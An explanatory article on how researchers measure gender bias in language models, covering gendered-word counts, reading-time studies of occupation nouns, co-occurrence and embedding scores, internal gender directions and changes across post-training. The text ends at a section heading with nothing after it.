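# Measuring gender in language models with occupation nouns and other probes, beyond counts of gendered words

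## What are gendered markers, and what does counting them show?

A language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. The training text reflects how its writers tend to describe women and men, and researchers have spent about a decade measuring how much of this the models learn.

The simplest measurement counts gendered markers, which are words or word forms that explicitly indicate gender, such as "she", "father", "Mrs" or the feminine noun endings in some languages. A marker count compares the total numbers of female and male markers in one text or in millions. Language also conveys gender in other ways, and a marker count captures only some of them.

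### Four kinds of gender in language

Stańczak's doctoral thesis, *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2023), distinguishes four kinds of gender that studies of language tend to treat as one.

Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes, and other words must agree with the noun's class. The German and Polish words for "stork" are masculine, so the adjective in "a beautiful stork" takes a masculine ending in both languages, whatever the sex of the bird. In Polish, the verb in "the stork built a nest" also takes a masculine ending. English nouns have no such classes, which is one reason to be careful about applying English results to languages that have them.

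Lexical gender is part of what a word means. A mother or a waitress, for example, is female by definition. Referential gender is the gender of the person a speaker has in mind. In "the doctor finished her rounds", the word "doctor" doesn't specify a gender, but "her" indicates that the doctor is female.

The fourth kind depends on what people expect. "Nurse" can refer to a man or a woman, but many readers picture a woman. Stańczak includes this in a broader category, (bio-)social gender, which also covers a person's identity and how they express it. For occupation nouns, the nouns for people's jobs, only the stereotype matters, so "stereotypical gender" is a plainer name.

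A short sentence can contain several gender cues. In "The nurse rang her mother", "her" indicates the nurse's gender, "mother" indicates another person's, and "nurse" is stereotypically associated with women. A marker count includes "her" and, depending on the word list, perhaps "mother", but not "nurse".

### What researchers measure, and why it matters

Researchers can look for gender in a model's training text, in the text it writes in response to a prompt, and inside the model itself. As a model processes a text, it turns each word into a long list of numbers (768 of them in BERT, an early and much-studied model). Stańczak describes the usual technique for studying these numbers, which is to train a small separate classifier to predict a property, such as masculine or feminine, from the numbers alone. If the classifier succeeds, the numbers contain information about that property. Counting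 gendered markers requires words, so it applies only to training text and output.

*More of the Same* (Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *who* is represented in a text from *how* they are represented. Suppose a model writes a hundred biographies of engineers, forty about women and sixty about men. Those numbers describe who is represented, and we can get them by counting gendered markers. How they are represented is a matter of content, such as whether the women's biographies dwell on the obstacles they overcame and the men's on what they built. For this, markers can only be used to group the biographies by gender, and another method is needed to compare the groups.

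Both questions matter because of representational harm, which comes from how a group is depicted or left out. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) contrasts it with allocational harm, where people lose out on a job, a loan or a home because of the group they belong to. Its example of representational harm is an image search for "doctor" that returns more men than women. The results may shape people's beliefs about who doctors are, even though nobody has been refused anything.

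Definitions differ on what counts as harm. An influential one from 2017, quoted in *Lawyers are Dishonest?* (2021), refers to systems that "reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity". *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) defines harm by the content of the output, and includes stereotypes, skewed portrayals and erasure. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) argues that harm occurs only when an output helps to cement a harmful social hierarchy, an effect that cannot be observed in the text alone. If that is right, even a very lopsided word count does not demonstrate harm by itself, though it does show a condition under which harm is plausible.

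A higher number is not always an improvement either. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) lists both over-exposure and under-exposure of a group as harms. Mickel and colleagues observe in the first version of their paper that most categories in the published taxonomies concern how people are represented. Only the category covering attention, exposure and erasure concerns who is represented, so a marker count is directly relevant to just one of many types of harm.

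### How a marker count works

To count gendered markers, a researcher first fixes two lists of words, one female and one male. A program then counts the female markers (F) and male markers (M) in the text and computes a ratio, such as the female share of all markers, F / (F + M). If the aim is to sort texts, a rule assigns each text a label based on the totals.

The Gender Association Method of Mickel and colleagues is a recent and unusually well-documented example. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini and Meta's Llama-3.1-70b for personas and biographies of people in 63 occupations. The prompts did not mention gender, so the researchers had to assign one to each text afterwards to find out whom the models had written about.

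Their program keeps three totals. The female total counts "she", "her", "hers", "herself", "female", "Mrs" and "Ms". The male total counts "he", "him", "his", "himself", "male" and "Mr". A neutral total counts "they" and "their". The program also checks whether the text contains "nonbinary", "non-binary" or "they/them". It then decides as follows:

1. If one of those non-binary terms is present and the neutral total exceeds the female and male totals combined, the text is non-binary.
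2. If no such term is present, the larger of the female and male totals wins, and the neutral total plays no part.
3. If a non-binary term is present but the first rule does not apply, the female or male total wins only if it exceeds the other two totals combined.
4. If nothing wins, the program drops the text.

Take an invented passage:

> Mrs Okafor is a baker. She opens the shop at five, and her brother drives the van. He says that people come for her rye bread.

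The female total is four ("Mrs", "She" and "her" twice). The male total is one, for "He", because "brother" is not on the list. The neutral total is zero and there is no non-binary term, so the text is classified as female under the second rule. Four of its five markers, or 80%, are female. The "He" refers to the brother, not the baker, but the method cannot tell whom a pronoun refers to. It relies on the main character having the most pronouns.

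Counting gendered markers is a reliable way to identify the gender of a biography's subject. Mickel and colleagues tested the method on texts for which they had specified the gender in the prompt, and it recovered that gender for 99.92% of the women, 99.85% of the men and 99.67% of the non-binary people. They used 100 texts for every combination of occupation, prompt and model, or 37,800 per gender. The method assigned the wrong gender to about three of the texts about women and two of those about men. Nearly all the remaining failures were texts that the program dropped.

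Now a second invented passage, this time in the first person:

> I have been a nurse for eleven years. My shift starts at seven. By the time the doctor comes round I have changed four dressings and talked a frightened patient into breakfast.

Every total is zero, so the female share would be 0/0, which is undefined. The program therefore drops the text. For the same reason, it drops a biography that calls its subject "they" throughout but never uses the term "non-binary".

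The accuracy figures don't reflect this, because a model told to write about a woman will nearly always write "she". Without such an instruction, the method could label 98.2% of the texts from Llama-3.1 and 94.3% of those from GPT-4o-mini, but only 80.5% of those from GPT-3.5. A gap of that size can matter. If 50 of 80 labelled texts are about women, the female share is 62.5%, but if another 20 texts are unlabelled, the share among all 100 could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The figure of more than 99.6% therefore measures only how well the method identifies gender when a text states it.

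### Earlier counts

Researchers were using marker counts like these well before 2025. *A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) groups them under "demographic representation". Three of the better-known counts differ in instructive ways.

*BOLD* (2021) gave language models the openings of Wikipedia sentences, such as "A flight nurse is a registered", and let them continue. One of its scores labels a text male if male words outnumber female ones, and neutral if there are none of either. Among continuations about science and technology by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, this score labeled 127 texts male and 17 female. The ratio is about 7.5 to 1, but it rests on only 144 of 4,153 texts. Across all professions and all sources of text, including Wikipedia's own sentences, the score labeled only about 5% of texts male or female, and the rest did not contribute to the comparison.

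*BOLD* also compared its word count with human judgement, which few of these studies do. Crowd workers read 1,020 of the texts, with the names of professions blanked out, and marked each as male, female or neutral. The count matched their labels 84.7% of the time. The workers agreed with at least 96% of the count's male and female labels, but with only 60% of its neutral ones. The sample apparently held far more gendered texts than the full set did, so the 60% figure can't be applied to ordinary output. Still, a male or female label from a marker count is trustworthy, and a neutral one is much less so. *BOLD* partly attributes the errors to its hand-picked word list, and proposes a second score to catch words only indirectly related to gender.

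*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmark known as HELM, pools the markers from everything a model has written for a given task, rather than labeling each text, and measures how far the result is from an even split. With two genders, this distance is the gap between the female share and one half, so the maximum is 0.5. Thirty female markers and seventy male ones give 0.2, as do seventy female and thirty male, so the score shows the size of a skew but not its direction. Pooling can also hide how the markers are spread across texts. If one long text contains "she" twelve times and three short ones contain "he" four times each, the score is zero, although three of the four texts are about men.

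HELM also measures what it calls stereotypical associations. It runs the same count separately for each word on a list of professions, using only the texts in which that word occurs, and averages the distances. A model that made every nurse female and every carpenter male, with equal numbers of female and male markers overall, would get the best possible score on the first measure (0) and the worst possible on the second (0.5).

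The report on *Llama 2* (2023), a model from Meta, applies the idea to training text by counting the documents that contain at least one word from the "she" group and those that contain at least one from the "he" group. Among English documents with a "he", "she" or "they" word, 50.7% had a "he" word and 28.5% had a "she" word. A document can count toward both figures. The Llama 2 team suggested that the model might therefore learn less about contexts that involve women and produce "he" more often, but the count does not test this.

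Relying on a single word list can mislead, because the same report finds men ahead when it counts pronouns but women ahead when it counts adjectives. Among documents that mention some term for gender or sex, 50.0% contain "female" and only 39.1% contain "male". *ROBBIE* (2023) likewise found "female" more often than "male" in most of the training corpora it examined. The Llama 2 report gives markedness as a likely reason. Writers label the case they regard as unusual, so "female engineer" is a common phrase, while a male engineer is just called an engineer. If so, a high count of "female" may be a sign that writers treat men as the default.

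Even on the bakery passage the four methods do not quite agree.

| Method | Female words on the list (the male list mirrors it) | What it counts | Result for the bakery passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mickel and colleagues | she, her, hers, herself, female, Ms, Mrs | Markers per text, then a label | 4 to 1, female |
| *BOLD* | she, she's, her, hers, herself, woman, women, girl, girls | Markers per text, then a label | 3 to 1, female |
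| *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* | she, her, hers, herself, female, woman, girl, mother, daughter, sister, aunt, niece and most of their plurals | Markers pooled over all texts | 3 to 2, distance 0.1 |
| *Llama 2* | she, her, hers, herself | Documents with at least one marker | One document in each group |

The differences are small here because the passage is short and has one main character. But the same text has a female share of 80% under one list and 60% under another, and both figures are correct. Percentages from different studies are comparable only when the lists and units match.

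### What counts are good for

Counting gendered words takes very little computation, requires no second model as a judge, and is as easy to do on a training corpus as on a paragraph. This is presumably why developers and benchmark builders keep using it.

Counting gendered markers is also transparent. Mickel and colleagues chose their method over using a language model as a classifier partly because anyone can see why a text received its label. *I'm sorry to hear that* (2022), which introduced the list of descriptors that the Llama 2 team used, similarly argues that word lists let researchers trace an odd result to a particular term. It also notes the drawback that such a list contains only the terms its compilers thought of, in this case only terms in American English.

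Readers can easily find mistakes in a published word list, whereas a comparable error inside a trained classifier would be much harder to spot. HELM's female list has "femen" where the male list has "males". This is apparently a slip for "females", which the benchmark therefore never counts. One of the lists in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models* (2019) has "wife" among the male words and "husband" among the female ones, although the plurals "wives" and "husbands" are on the expected sides.

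Counts are most useful for detecting absence, because a zero is harder to explain away than a ratio of 60 to 40, where people can disagree about what the right ratio would be. In the first version of their paper, Mickel and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1 produced no text labelled non-binary for any of the 63 occupations, and that GPT-4o-mini produced none for 35 of them. About 1.6% of people in the United States identify as non-binary, so one would expect some among thousands of texts. However, the program looks for an explicit term, so the zeros mean only that no labelled character was openly non-binary. A few characters called "they" could be among the fifth of GPT-3.5's texts that the program discarded.

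The nurse's account of the morning shift would also be discarded. It names an occupation, describes several tasks and has a distinctive voice, and a reader may well picture a woman or a man. If so, what in the passage suggested that picture, and how could anyone measure it?

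## How can a noun with no gender marking carry gender?

In that account of the morning shift, the word "nurse" is the obvious place to look for gender. The word has no feminine ending in English, so any gender it conveys has to come from what people or models have learned about nurses. Psychologists were already measuring this effect in human readers in the 1990s.

### What readers expect

The usual method relies on readers slowing down at words they don't expect. If someone reads "the secretary" and assumes nothing about gender, "himself" and "herself" should be equally easy to read a few words later. If "himself" takes longer, the reader was probably expecting a woman.

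Carreiras, Garnham and colleagues (1996), in *The use of stereotypical gender information in constructing a mental model*, ran four experiments of this kind. People read texts of one to three sentences at their own pace. The first sentence introduced a person in a stereotypically masculine role (such as doctor), a stereotypically feminine one (such as nurse) or a neutral one, and the last contained "he" or "she". In English, people took longer to read the last sentence when the pronoun clashed with the stereotype.

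The other three experiments were in Spanish, where the article before the noun (*el* or *la*) can reveal the person's gender immediately. Readers slowed down on the first sentence if the article clashed with the stereotype, and no longer slowed down on the last one. So "she" is hard to read after a masculine job title only when the reader has nothing but the stereotype to go on.

In *Comprehending Pronouns*, Kennison and Trofe first collected gender stereotype ratings for 405 nouns and compounds, then kept 32 with a strong male stereotype and 32 with a strong female one. Participants read pairs of sentences, the first about an executive or a secretary, for example, and the second with "he" or "she" as its subject. When the pronoun clashed with the stereotype, readers again slowed down in the two stretches of text just after the pronoun. Using only strong stereotypes makes for a clean experiment,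 but it leaves out more than 80% of the rated nouns, so we learn little about words with weaker stereotypes.

Readers seem to form gender expectations from occupation nouns with little effort. In *The processing of stereotype-relevant information during reading*, Häcker (2009) tracked people's eyes as they read sentences such as "Last week the secretary familiarised himself with the new photocopier". Readers looked longer at a pronoun that clashed with the stereotype, and they noticed the clash even while holding a five-digit number in memory.

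Häcker then added a second sentence about the same secretary. If it repeated the word "secretary", a second "himself" slowed readers again, although they already knew that this secretary was a man. The delay disappeared when the sentence left the word out. The noun apparently brings the stereotype back each time it occurs. In another experiment, people saw a single word such as "secretary" or "mechanic", followed by a picture of a face, and sorted the face as female or male. They were faster when the face matched the job's stereotype.

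Hammond-Thrasher (2023), in *Personality and Politics in the Comprehension of Gender Stereotypes*, gave 215 people 80 three-sentence stories and asked whether the last sentence was a sensible continuation. Stories seemed less sensible when a character's gender clashed with the stereotype of their occupation, and the effect was larger for men in feminine occupations than for women in masculine ones. An average over all nouns would hide this difference between "he" after "nurse" and "she" after "carpenter". The stories also paired the occupation with a stereotyped adjective, such as "dominant" or "submissive". A clash with the adjective mattered less than a clash with the noun, and stories with both clashes seemed least sensible.

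### Counting a noun's neighbours

A language model has never met a nurse. It has only text, in which some nouns turn up near "she" and "her" more often than others, and the simplest scores measure just that. For a noun w, let c(w,m) be the number of times it occurs near a male marker and c(w,f) the number of times it occurs near a female one. "Near" means within a fixed window, such as ten words. The co-occurrence score is

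|log(c(w,m) / c(w,f))|

An even split gives a ratio of 1, which has a logarithm of zero. Ratios of four to one and one to four have logarithms equally far from zero.

The vertical bars denote the absolute value, which removes the sign. The example uses invented counts from a corpus with three million male markers and one million female ones. The signed scores in the table use the inverted ratio, so a positive score means a female lean.

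| Noun | Near male markers | Near female markers | Absolute score | Signed score | Signed score, corrected for marker totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 200 | 800 | 1.39 | +1.39 | +2.48 |
| carpenter | 800 | 200 | 1.39 | −1.39 | −0.29 |
| baker | 300 | 100 | 1.10 | −1.10 | 0 |

"Nurse" and "carpenter" have the same absolute score, and they would keep it if we swapped every "he" and "she" near them. A text full of male nurses and female carpenters would therefore score the same as a conventional one. The absolute score is adequate for measuring how far a list of nouns is from even on average, but it doesn't show which way each noun leans, and that is most of what we want to know about stereotypes.

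The last column deals with another problem. If a corpus has three male markers for every female one, a noun with no lean at all will still have three times as many male neighbours. "Baker" is such a noun, and its raw score makes it look male. The remedy is to divide each count by the total for that gender before taking the ratio:

log(P(w|f) / P(w|m))

P(w|f) is the chance of finding the noun near a female marker, and P(w|m) is the chance of finding it near a male one. After the correction, "nurse" has a strong female association and "carpenter" has only a slight male one.

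The three-to-one corpus is realistic. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics Based on Word Embeddings*, counted "he" 11.8 million times in the English Wikipedia of 2021 and "she" 3.5 million times. Their eight male words occur about 24.8 million times in total, and their eight female words about 8.4 million.

They derive the corrected score from pointwise mutual information (PMI), an older measure of how much more often two things occur together than chance would predict:

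PMI(w,f) = log(P(w,f) / (P(w) × P(f)))

Subtracting the male version from the female one cancels out P(w), the noun's own frequency, and leaves the corrected score. If a noun never occurs near words for one gender, the ratio would involve a zero, so a small constant is added to prevent this.

### From neighbours to word embeddings

A word embedding is a list of numbers that summarises a word's neighbours, so that a program can compare the word with others. *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence* (Rekabsaz, West and colleagues, 2018) describes how one common method, Skip-gram, produces these lists. Each word w has a list of numbers v, and each possible neighbour c has another list u. The program multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results to get the dot product, and converts that into a probability that the pair occurs together in the text.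 Training raises this probability for pairs from the corpus and lowers it for random pairs.

Words that occur near the same words therefore end up with similar numbers. "Nurse" and "she" can become similar because they occur together, and also because both occur near "midwife".

The usual measure of similarity between two lists is the cosine, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths as vectors. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Two main gender scores use the cosine.

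Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed one of them in 2016. They subtract the numbers for "he" from those for "she", the numbers for "man" from those for "woman", and so on through a set of pairs. A standard technique, principal component analysis, then finds the single direction that accounts for most of the variation in these differences. This is the gender direction, and the cosine between it and a noun is the noun's score. In the variant that Rekabsaz and colleagues use, the score is the projection

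score(w) = (d · v) / ‖d‖

where d is the gender direction, v is the noun's list of numbers and ‖d‖ is the length of d. Positive scores are female if the subtraction ran from "she" to "he", as it does here.

The Word Embedding Association Test, which Caliskan and colleagues published in 2017, does without a direction. It compares the noun with every word on a female list and every word on a male list:

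score(w) = average cosine with the female words − average cosine with the male words

The full procedure is a statistical test for whether a bias exists, but studies of single nouns use only this difference of averages.

A toy example with two numbers per word shows how both scores work. Real embeddings have hundreds; Rekabsaz and colleagues used 300. Let "she" be (0.6, 0.8) and "he" be (−0.6, 0.8). Let "nurse" be (0.8, 0.6) and "carpenter" be (−0.28, 0.96). All four have length 1, so the cosine between any two is their dot product.

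With a single word pair, the gender direction is "she" minus "he", or (1.2, 0). The projection of "nurse" onto it is (1.2 × 0.8) / 1.2 = 0.8, and that of "carpenter" is −0.28. The association score is a word's cosine with "she" minus its cosine with "he", which gives 0.96 − 0 = 0.96 for "nurse" and 0.6 − 0.936 = −0.336 for "carpenter".

Each association score here is exactly 1.2 times the projection. With any single pair of word vectors of length 1, the score is a fixed multiple of the projection, so the two methods make the same measurement on different scales. They differ with longer word lists, because the association score averages over all the words and the projection uses only the direction that their differences share.

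Rekabsaz and colleagues tested whether neighbouring words cause an occupation noun's gender lean by changing those words. They copied the sentences of the English Wikipedia, exchanged every female word in the copies for its male counterpart and vice versa, added the copies to the original text and trained new embeddings. They then followed ten occupation nouns that had leaned clearly one way, five female and five male. Adding half of the copies moved the lean of all ten towards zero, and adding the rest brought it within the range that the researchers treat as unbiased. This is good evidence that the nouns had acquired their gender from the words around them. Editing the embeddings after training is much less thorough, as a later section explains.

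### First names and jobs inside a language model

Skip-gram gives "nurse" the same numbers in every sentence. A modern language model recomputes a word's numbers for each sentence from the text before it, so an occupation noun can alter the numbers of the words after it. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect on first names in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*.

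They used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, four fairly small models whose internal numbers can be inspected. To find a gender direction in each, they took nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he", collected 3,000 Wikipedia sentences for each word, and copied each sentence with the word swapped for its partner. They then averaged each word's numbers over its 6,000 contexts and applied the same principal component analysis as before. They left out "Mary" and "John", which were in the original 2016 word list, because they wanted to test names.

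A single direction can't capture everything a model has learned about gender. One test of how much it captures is to train a simple classifier to sort 470 first names into female and male, once using all of a name's internal numbers and once using only its position along the gender direction. For Llama, accuracy was 75.5% with all the numbers and 75.2% with the position alone. OLMo and Phi did slightly better with the position alone, while Mistral fell from 74.0% to 67.8%. Random directions gave between 47% and 56%. The gender direction is a fair summary of what the models encode about names, but it is imprecise, since it misclassifies about a quarter of them.

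The names ranged from almost always male to almost always female in United States records, with some ambiguous ones in between. In all four models, names with a higher female share in those records were further along the direction. The models' answers also leaned more toward female for these names when the researchers asked whether a person with that name was male or female.

Then they added a job. Each prompt stated that someone with a given name was, for instance, a nurse or a comedian, and asked whether that person was male or female. An and colleagues ran this with 28 occupations, and with the word "person" as a neutral comparison. They took two measurements:

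- The internal one compares the name's position along the gender direction before and after the occupation noun. The name occurs on both sides of it, and the model reads from left to right, so the first occurrence cannot reflect the job.
- The output one uses the raw scores that the model gives to "female" and "male" as its next word. If these are a and b, the probability of "female" is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point for "female" gives about 73%. All other answers drop out of the calculation, including any refusal to guess.

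Among names with a similar female share, both measurements shifted towards the female end for feminine occupations and towards the male end for masculine ones. The output moved most for ambiguous names such as Dakota, which belongs to a woman about 30% of the time. Strongly gendered names mostly kept their gender whatever the job, except in OLMo. Human readers behaved somewhat similarly in the Spanish experiments, where the stereotype stopped affecting their reading of the later sentence once the article had shown the person's gender.

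#### Does the internal shift predict behaviour?

An and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse to test whether a name changes the occupation a model assigns. They took 270 biographies for each of the 28 occupations, half about women and half about men, and removed the names and gendered pronouns. They then inserted each of the 470 names into every biography and asked the model for the person's occupation, which made 3,553,200 prompts per model.

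For each name, the researchers recorded how often the model identified the right occupation and correlated that rate with the name's female share. A correlation of zero would mean the two had no linear relation. In Llama, the correlation was 0.68 for dietitians, whose biographies are 92.8% women's, and −0.55 for pastors, whose biographies are 24.1% women's. For one dietitian's biography, the prediction was "personal trainer" when the name was Duc, Hunter or Dakota, and "dietitian" when it was Ivory, Laquinta or Bonnie.

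That biography also mentions a pregnancy and "becoming a new mom", so it indicated gender even without names and pronouns. A man's name still counted against the correct answer in the model's prediction.

To connect this with the internals, the researchers correlated each name's position along the gender direction with the probability that the model gave to the right occupation. They did this separately for every occupation, and compared the results with the behavioural correlations. The two sets matched moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral. (A rank correlation compares the order of two lists, and 1 means that the order is identical.)

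The internal measure missed the models' biased behaviour for nurses and journalists, and it indicated a bias for physicians and accountants that did not appear in behaviour. "Nurse" carries about as strong a gender stereotype as any English word, so a measure that misses it can't replace testing the model's behaviour. The evidence is also correlational. Names differ in more than gender, for example in how common they are and how the model splits them into pieces. A stronger test would change only the model's internal representation of gender and check whether the predicted job changed.

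The models are small by present standards, with between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). An and colleagues leave open whether larger models show the same patterns.

### Two objections to embedding scores

Valentini and colleagues found that embedding scores partly measure how common a word is. They trained Skip-gram and GloVe, another widely used type of embedding, on the 2021 Wikipedia and computed the association score for more than 220,000 words. Common words leaned male on average with both methods, and rare words leaned female with GloVe.

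Common words could have leaned male because they really do appear more often near male words in Wikipedia. To test this, they shuffled the whole corpus at random five times. Shuffling preserves each word's frequency but destroys its contexts, so no noun can have a real association with either gender. Common words still leaned male, and the lean was large for words that occur more than about 10,000 times. The corrected co-occurrence score showed no clear dependence on frequency, only a slight male lean at all frequencies.

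Embeddings appear to encode word frequency as well as meaning. Because "he" is much more common than "she", other common words may come out closer to "he". If so, part of the gap in embedding score between a common job title and a rare one may come from word frequency rather than gender, and a ranking of occupations by that score needs a check against frequency.

The objection concerns only English embeddings with one fixed list of numbers per word, at default settings. It applies less to the before-and-after shift that An and colleagues measured than to comparisons between different names, because the shift compares each name with itself.

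Rekabsaz and colleagues object more fundamentally to using similarity at all. They distinguish first-order association, where two words occur near each other, from second-order association, where two words share neighbours. Cosine scores are second-order. They calculated which shared neighbours pushed "nurse" furthest towards the female side, and the top five were "midwife", "nurse", "matron", "nursing" and "Filipina". The words on the male side were "enlisted", "surgeon", "sergeant", "apprenticed" and "electrician". Most of these words are about work, and counting "nurse" as evidence that nurses are female is circular.

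They therefore compared several scores with the real proportion of women in United States occupations, using one set of 40 occupations and another of 96. These are the rank correlations:

| Score | Type | 40 occupations | 96 occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence counts (a PMI variant) | First-order | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| GloVe, average cosine | Second-order | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| GloVe, co-occurrence rebuilt from the embedding | First-order | 0.56 | 0.42 |
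| Skip-gram, average cosine | Second-order | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Skip-gram, co-occurrence rebuilt from the embedding | First-order | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The best score comes from a first-order measure. Rekabsaz and colleagues used a trained Skip-gram model to estimate how likely each noun is to occur near each gendered word, which smooths out chance variation in raw counts. Plain counts clearly beat both cosine scores on the larger set and fall just short of GloVe's on the smaller one. Under Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line instead of whether their order matches, plain counts come slightly below the best cosine score on both sets. The comparison therefore supports first-order association when the embedding is Skip-gram, but the evidence is mixed for GloVe, and plain counts do about as well as embeddings.

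Second-order scores also have an advantage, because similarity can pick up a connection that nobody thought to list. A first-order score registers only the gendered words on the researcher's list, and Valentini and colleagues concede that it cannot capture synonyms, so the list may need several terms for the same idea. Whether "midwife" should count towards the gender of "nurse" depends on the purpose. The link through "midwife" contaminates a measure of how a text pairs jobs with women and men, but it could be part of the answer for someone who wants to know what a model might infer about a nurse.

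The comparison with labour statistics is also open to question. Rekabsaz and colleagues assume that gender in a corpus follows gender in the workforce, and they test whether a score ranks occupations in the same order as the statistics do. A text could produce a perfect rank correlation and still exaggerate the gender imbalance in every job, for example by making every nurse a woman and every carpenter a man.

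## Can the counts be balanced while the occupational stereotypes stay?

Suppose two models each write 100 stories, 50 about nurses and 50 about engineers. One model makes every nurse a woman and every engineer a man, while the other makes half of each group women.

| | Female nurses | Female engineers | Female share of all stories | Gap between the occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50% | 100 points |
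| Second model | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50% | 0 points |

Both models have a female share of exactly 50% across the whole set. The difference between them appears only in the share for each occupation.

Real totals are rarely this even. In several recent studies, chatbots wrote about more women than men. Those totals don't show whether adding women has also narrowed the differences between jobs.

### How the total can rise while the odds ratio stays the same

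If a share p of an occupation's characters are women, the odds of a female character are p / (1 − p). At 80% the odds are 4, or four women for every man. The next table shows the effect of tripling the odds for four occupations with invented starting shares.

| Occupation | Female share before | Odds before | Odds after | Female share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 80% | 4 | 12 | 92.3% |
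| baker | 50% | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| engineer | 20% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 42.9% |
| carpenter | 2% | 0.020 | 0.061 | 5.8% |
| Average | 38% | | | 54% |

The average female share is now closer to an even split, but the odds for nurses are still 16 times the odds for engineers (4 / 0.25 before, 12 / 0.75 after). The ratio between any two occupations' odds stays the same because the factor of three cancels out (3a / 3b = a / b). The order of the occupations doesn't change either.

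The gap between nurses and engineers shrinks from 60 percentage points to 49, while the gap between nurses and carpenters grows from 78 to 87. The odds triple for every occupation, but those for carpenters start so close to zero that they remain very low.

"The stereotypes stayed" could therefore mean that the odds ratios, the order of the occupations, or the gaps in percentage points stayed the same, and one of these can change while another doesn't. A reader of many stories about engineers would notice a change from 20% women to 43%, even if the odds ratio between engineers and nurses stayed the same.

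### Following one model through post-training

Developers first train a language model on raw text, then put it through post-training, which teaches it in stages to follow instructions and give the kind of answers people prefer. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) measured how these stages change the gender of fictional workers. They studied the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and a copy of the model from each stage.

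In their main prompts, Gadhia and colleagues named one of 15 occupations and stated whether the person had attended university, but gave no gender. They asked the model to write a narrative of up to 300 words and to fill in missing details, such as name, gender and ethnicity. They used four versions of the model, one from before post-training and one from after each of its three stages, and four settings for how random the output is. With 20 narratives for each combination of prompt, version and setting, this made 9,600 narratives. Another 9,600 came from prompts that did state a gender.

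To identify the gender of the person in each narrative, they had a second language model label it "male", "female" or "none". When the prompt had specified a gender, the label was correct 90.5% of the time, "none" 4.0% of the time and the wrong gender 5.5% of the time. They could not count pronouns instead, because 15.9% of these narratives (about 1,500) were in the first person and contained no gendered pronouns. Mickel and colleagues recovered more than 99% of specified genders by counting gender markers, so the failure rate of a count depends heavily on the prompts and the model.

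Each stage of post-training made female characters more likely than in the base model, the copy from before post-training:

| Stage | What the model learns from | Odds ratio for a female character, against the base model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers to imitate | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 |
| Direct preference optimisation | Pairs of better and worse answers | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 |
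| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Tasks with answers that a program can check | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 |

All three ratios are relative to the base model, so most of the rise had already happened by the end of fine-tuning. The intervals overlap widely, so the evidence that every stage is above the base model is much stronger than the evidence that each stage adds to the one before.

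#### What the regression can't show

These ratios come from a logistic regression, which has the form

log(odds of a female character) = constant + stage + occupation + education + randomness

Each term adds on a logarithmic scale, so it multiplies the odds of a female character. A university education, for example, multiplied them by 2.03. The differences between occupations were far larger. The odds for a secretary were 8.21 times the odds for an artist, and the corresponding ratios were 7.40 for a nurse, 1.10 for a doctor, 0.23 for an engineer, 0.14 for a programmer, 0.016 for a mechanic and 0.006 for a carpenter. The odds for secretaries were more than a thousand times those for carpenters, while all of post-training multiplied the odds by about three.

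However, the regression has only one number per stage, which changes the odds for all 15 occupations by the same factor, like the tripling in the invented example. The formula therefore keeps the odds ratio between secretaries and carpenters the same at every stage, whatever the narratives contain. This means the regression provides no evidence that the stereotypes survived post-training. A direct test would need a separate term for each combination of stage and occupation.

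The evidence that the stereotypes persist comes instead from the female share of characters that Gadhia and colleagues plot for each occupation at each stage, next to US labour statistics. In all but the most male-dominated occupations, the model made the character a woman more often than women hold the job in the US workforce, and the gap widened with each stage. Occupations such as carpenter and mechanic remained the least likely to have female characters. This fits how odds ratios work, since a ratio of 3.14 raises a female share of 50% to 76% but a share of 1% only to about 3%.

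The change of prompt and the choice of occupations both complicate the comparison with the base model. A base model continues text instead of following instructions, so its prompt was a first-person description that ended with "The [occupation] is", whereas the later copies received an instruction. Some of the jump at fine-tuning could come from this difference in wording. The researchers drew the 15 occupations at random from across a list sorted by the workforce's female share, but they also relied on preliminary tests of the model, and they acknowledge that this may have favoured occupations with a female lean. Still, the base model's female share exceeded the workforce's in nearly all of the 84 occupations they had considered, so post-training strengthened a female lean that was already there.

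#### The fine-tuning data don't explain the rise

If the model had simply copied its fine-tuning data, a count of gendered words in those data should predict the change. Gadhia and colleagues found 2,412,130 female words and 2,239,724 male ones, or 7.7% more female words. A model that reproduced that ratio would have female-to-male odds of about 1.08, well below an odds ratio of 2.31. The count may also be too high, since it includes words such as "miss" and "pop" even when they have nothing to do with gender.

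They then looked only at passages that mention the occupations, and used a classifier to label the gender of the person with the job. Most of the 15 occupations leaned male, the opposite direction from the total. The male lean makes the increase in female characters even harder to explain, and neither statistic predicts what the model did after training on the data.

### From the Dolma corpus to the first OLMo

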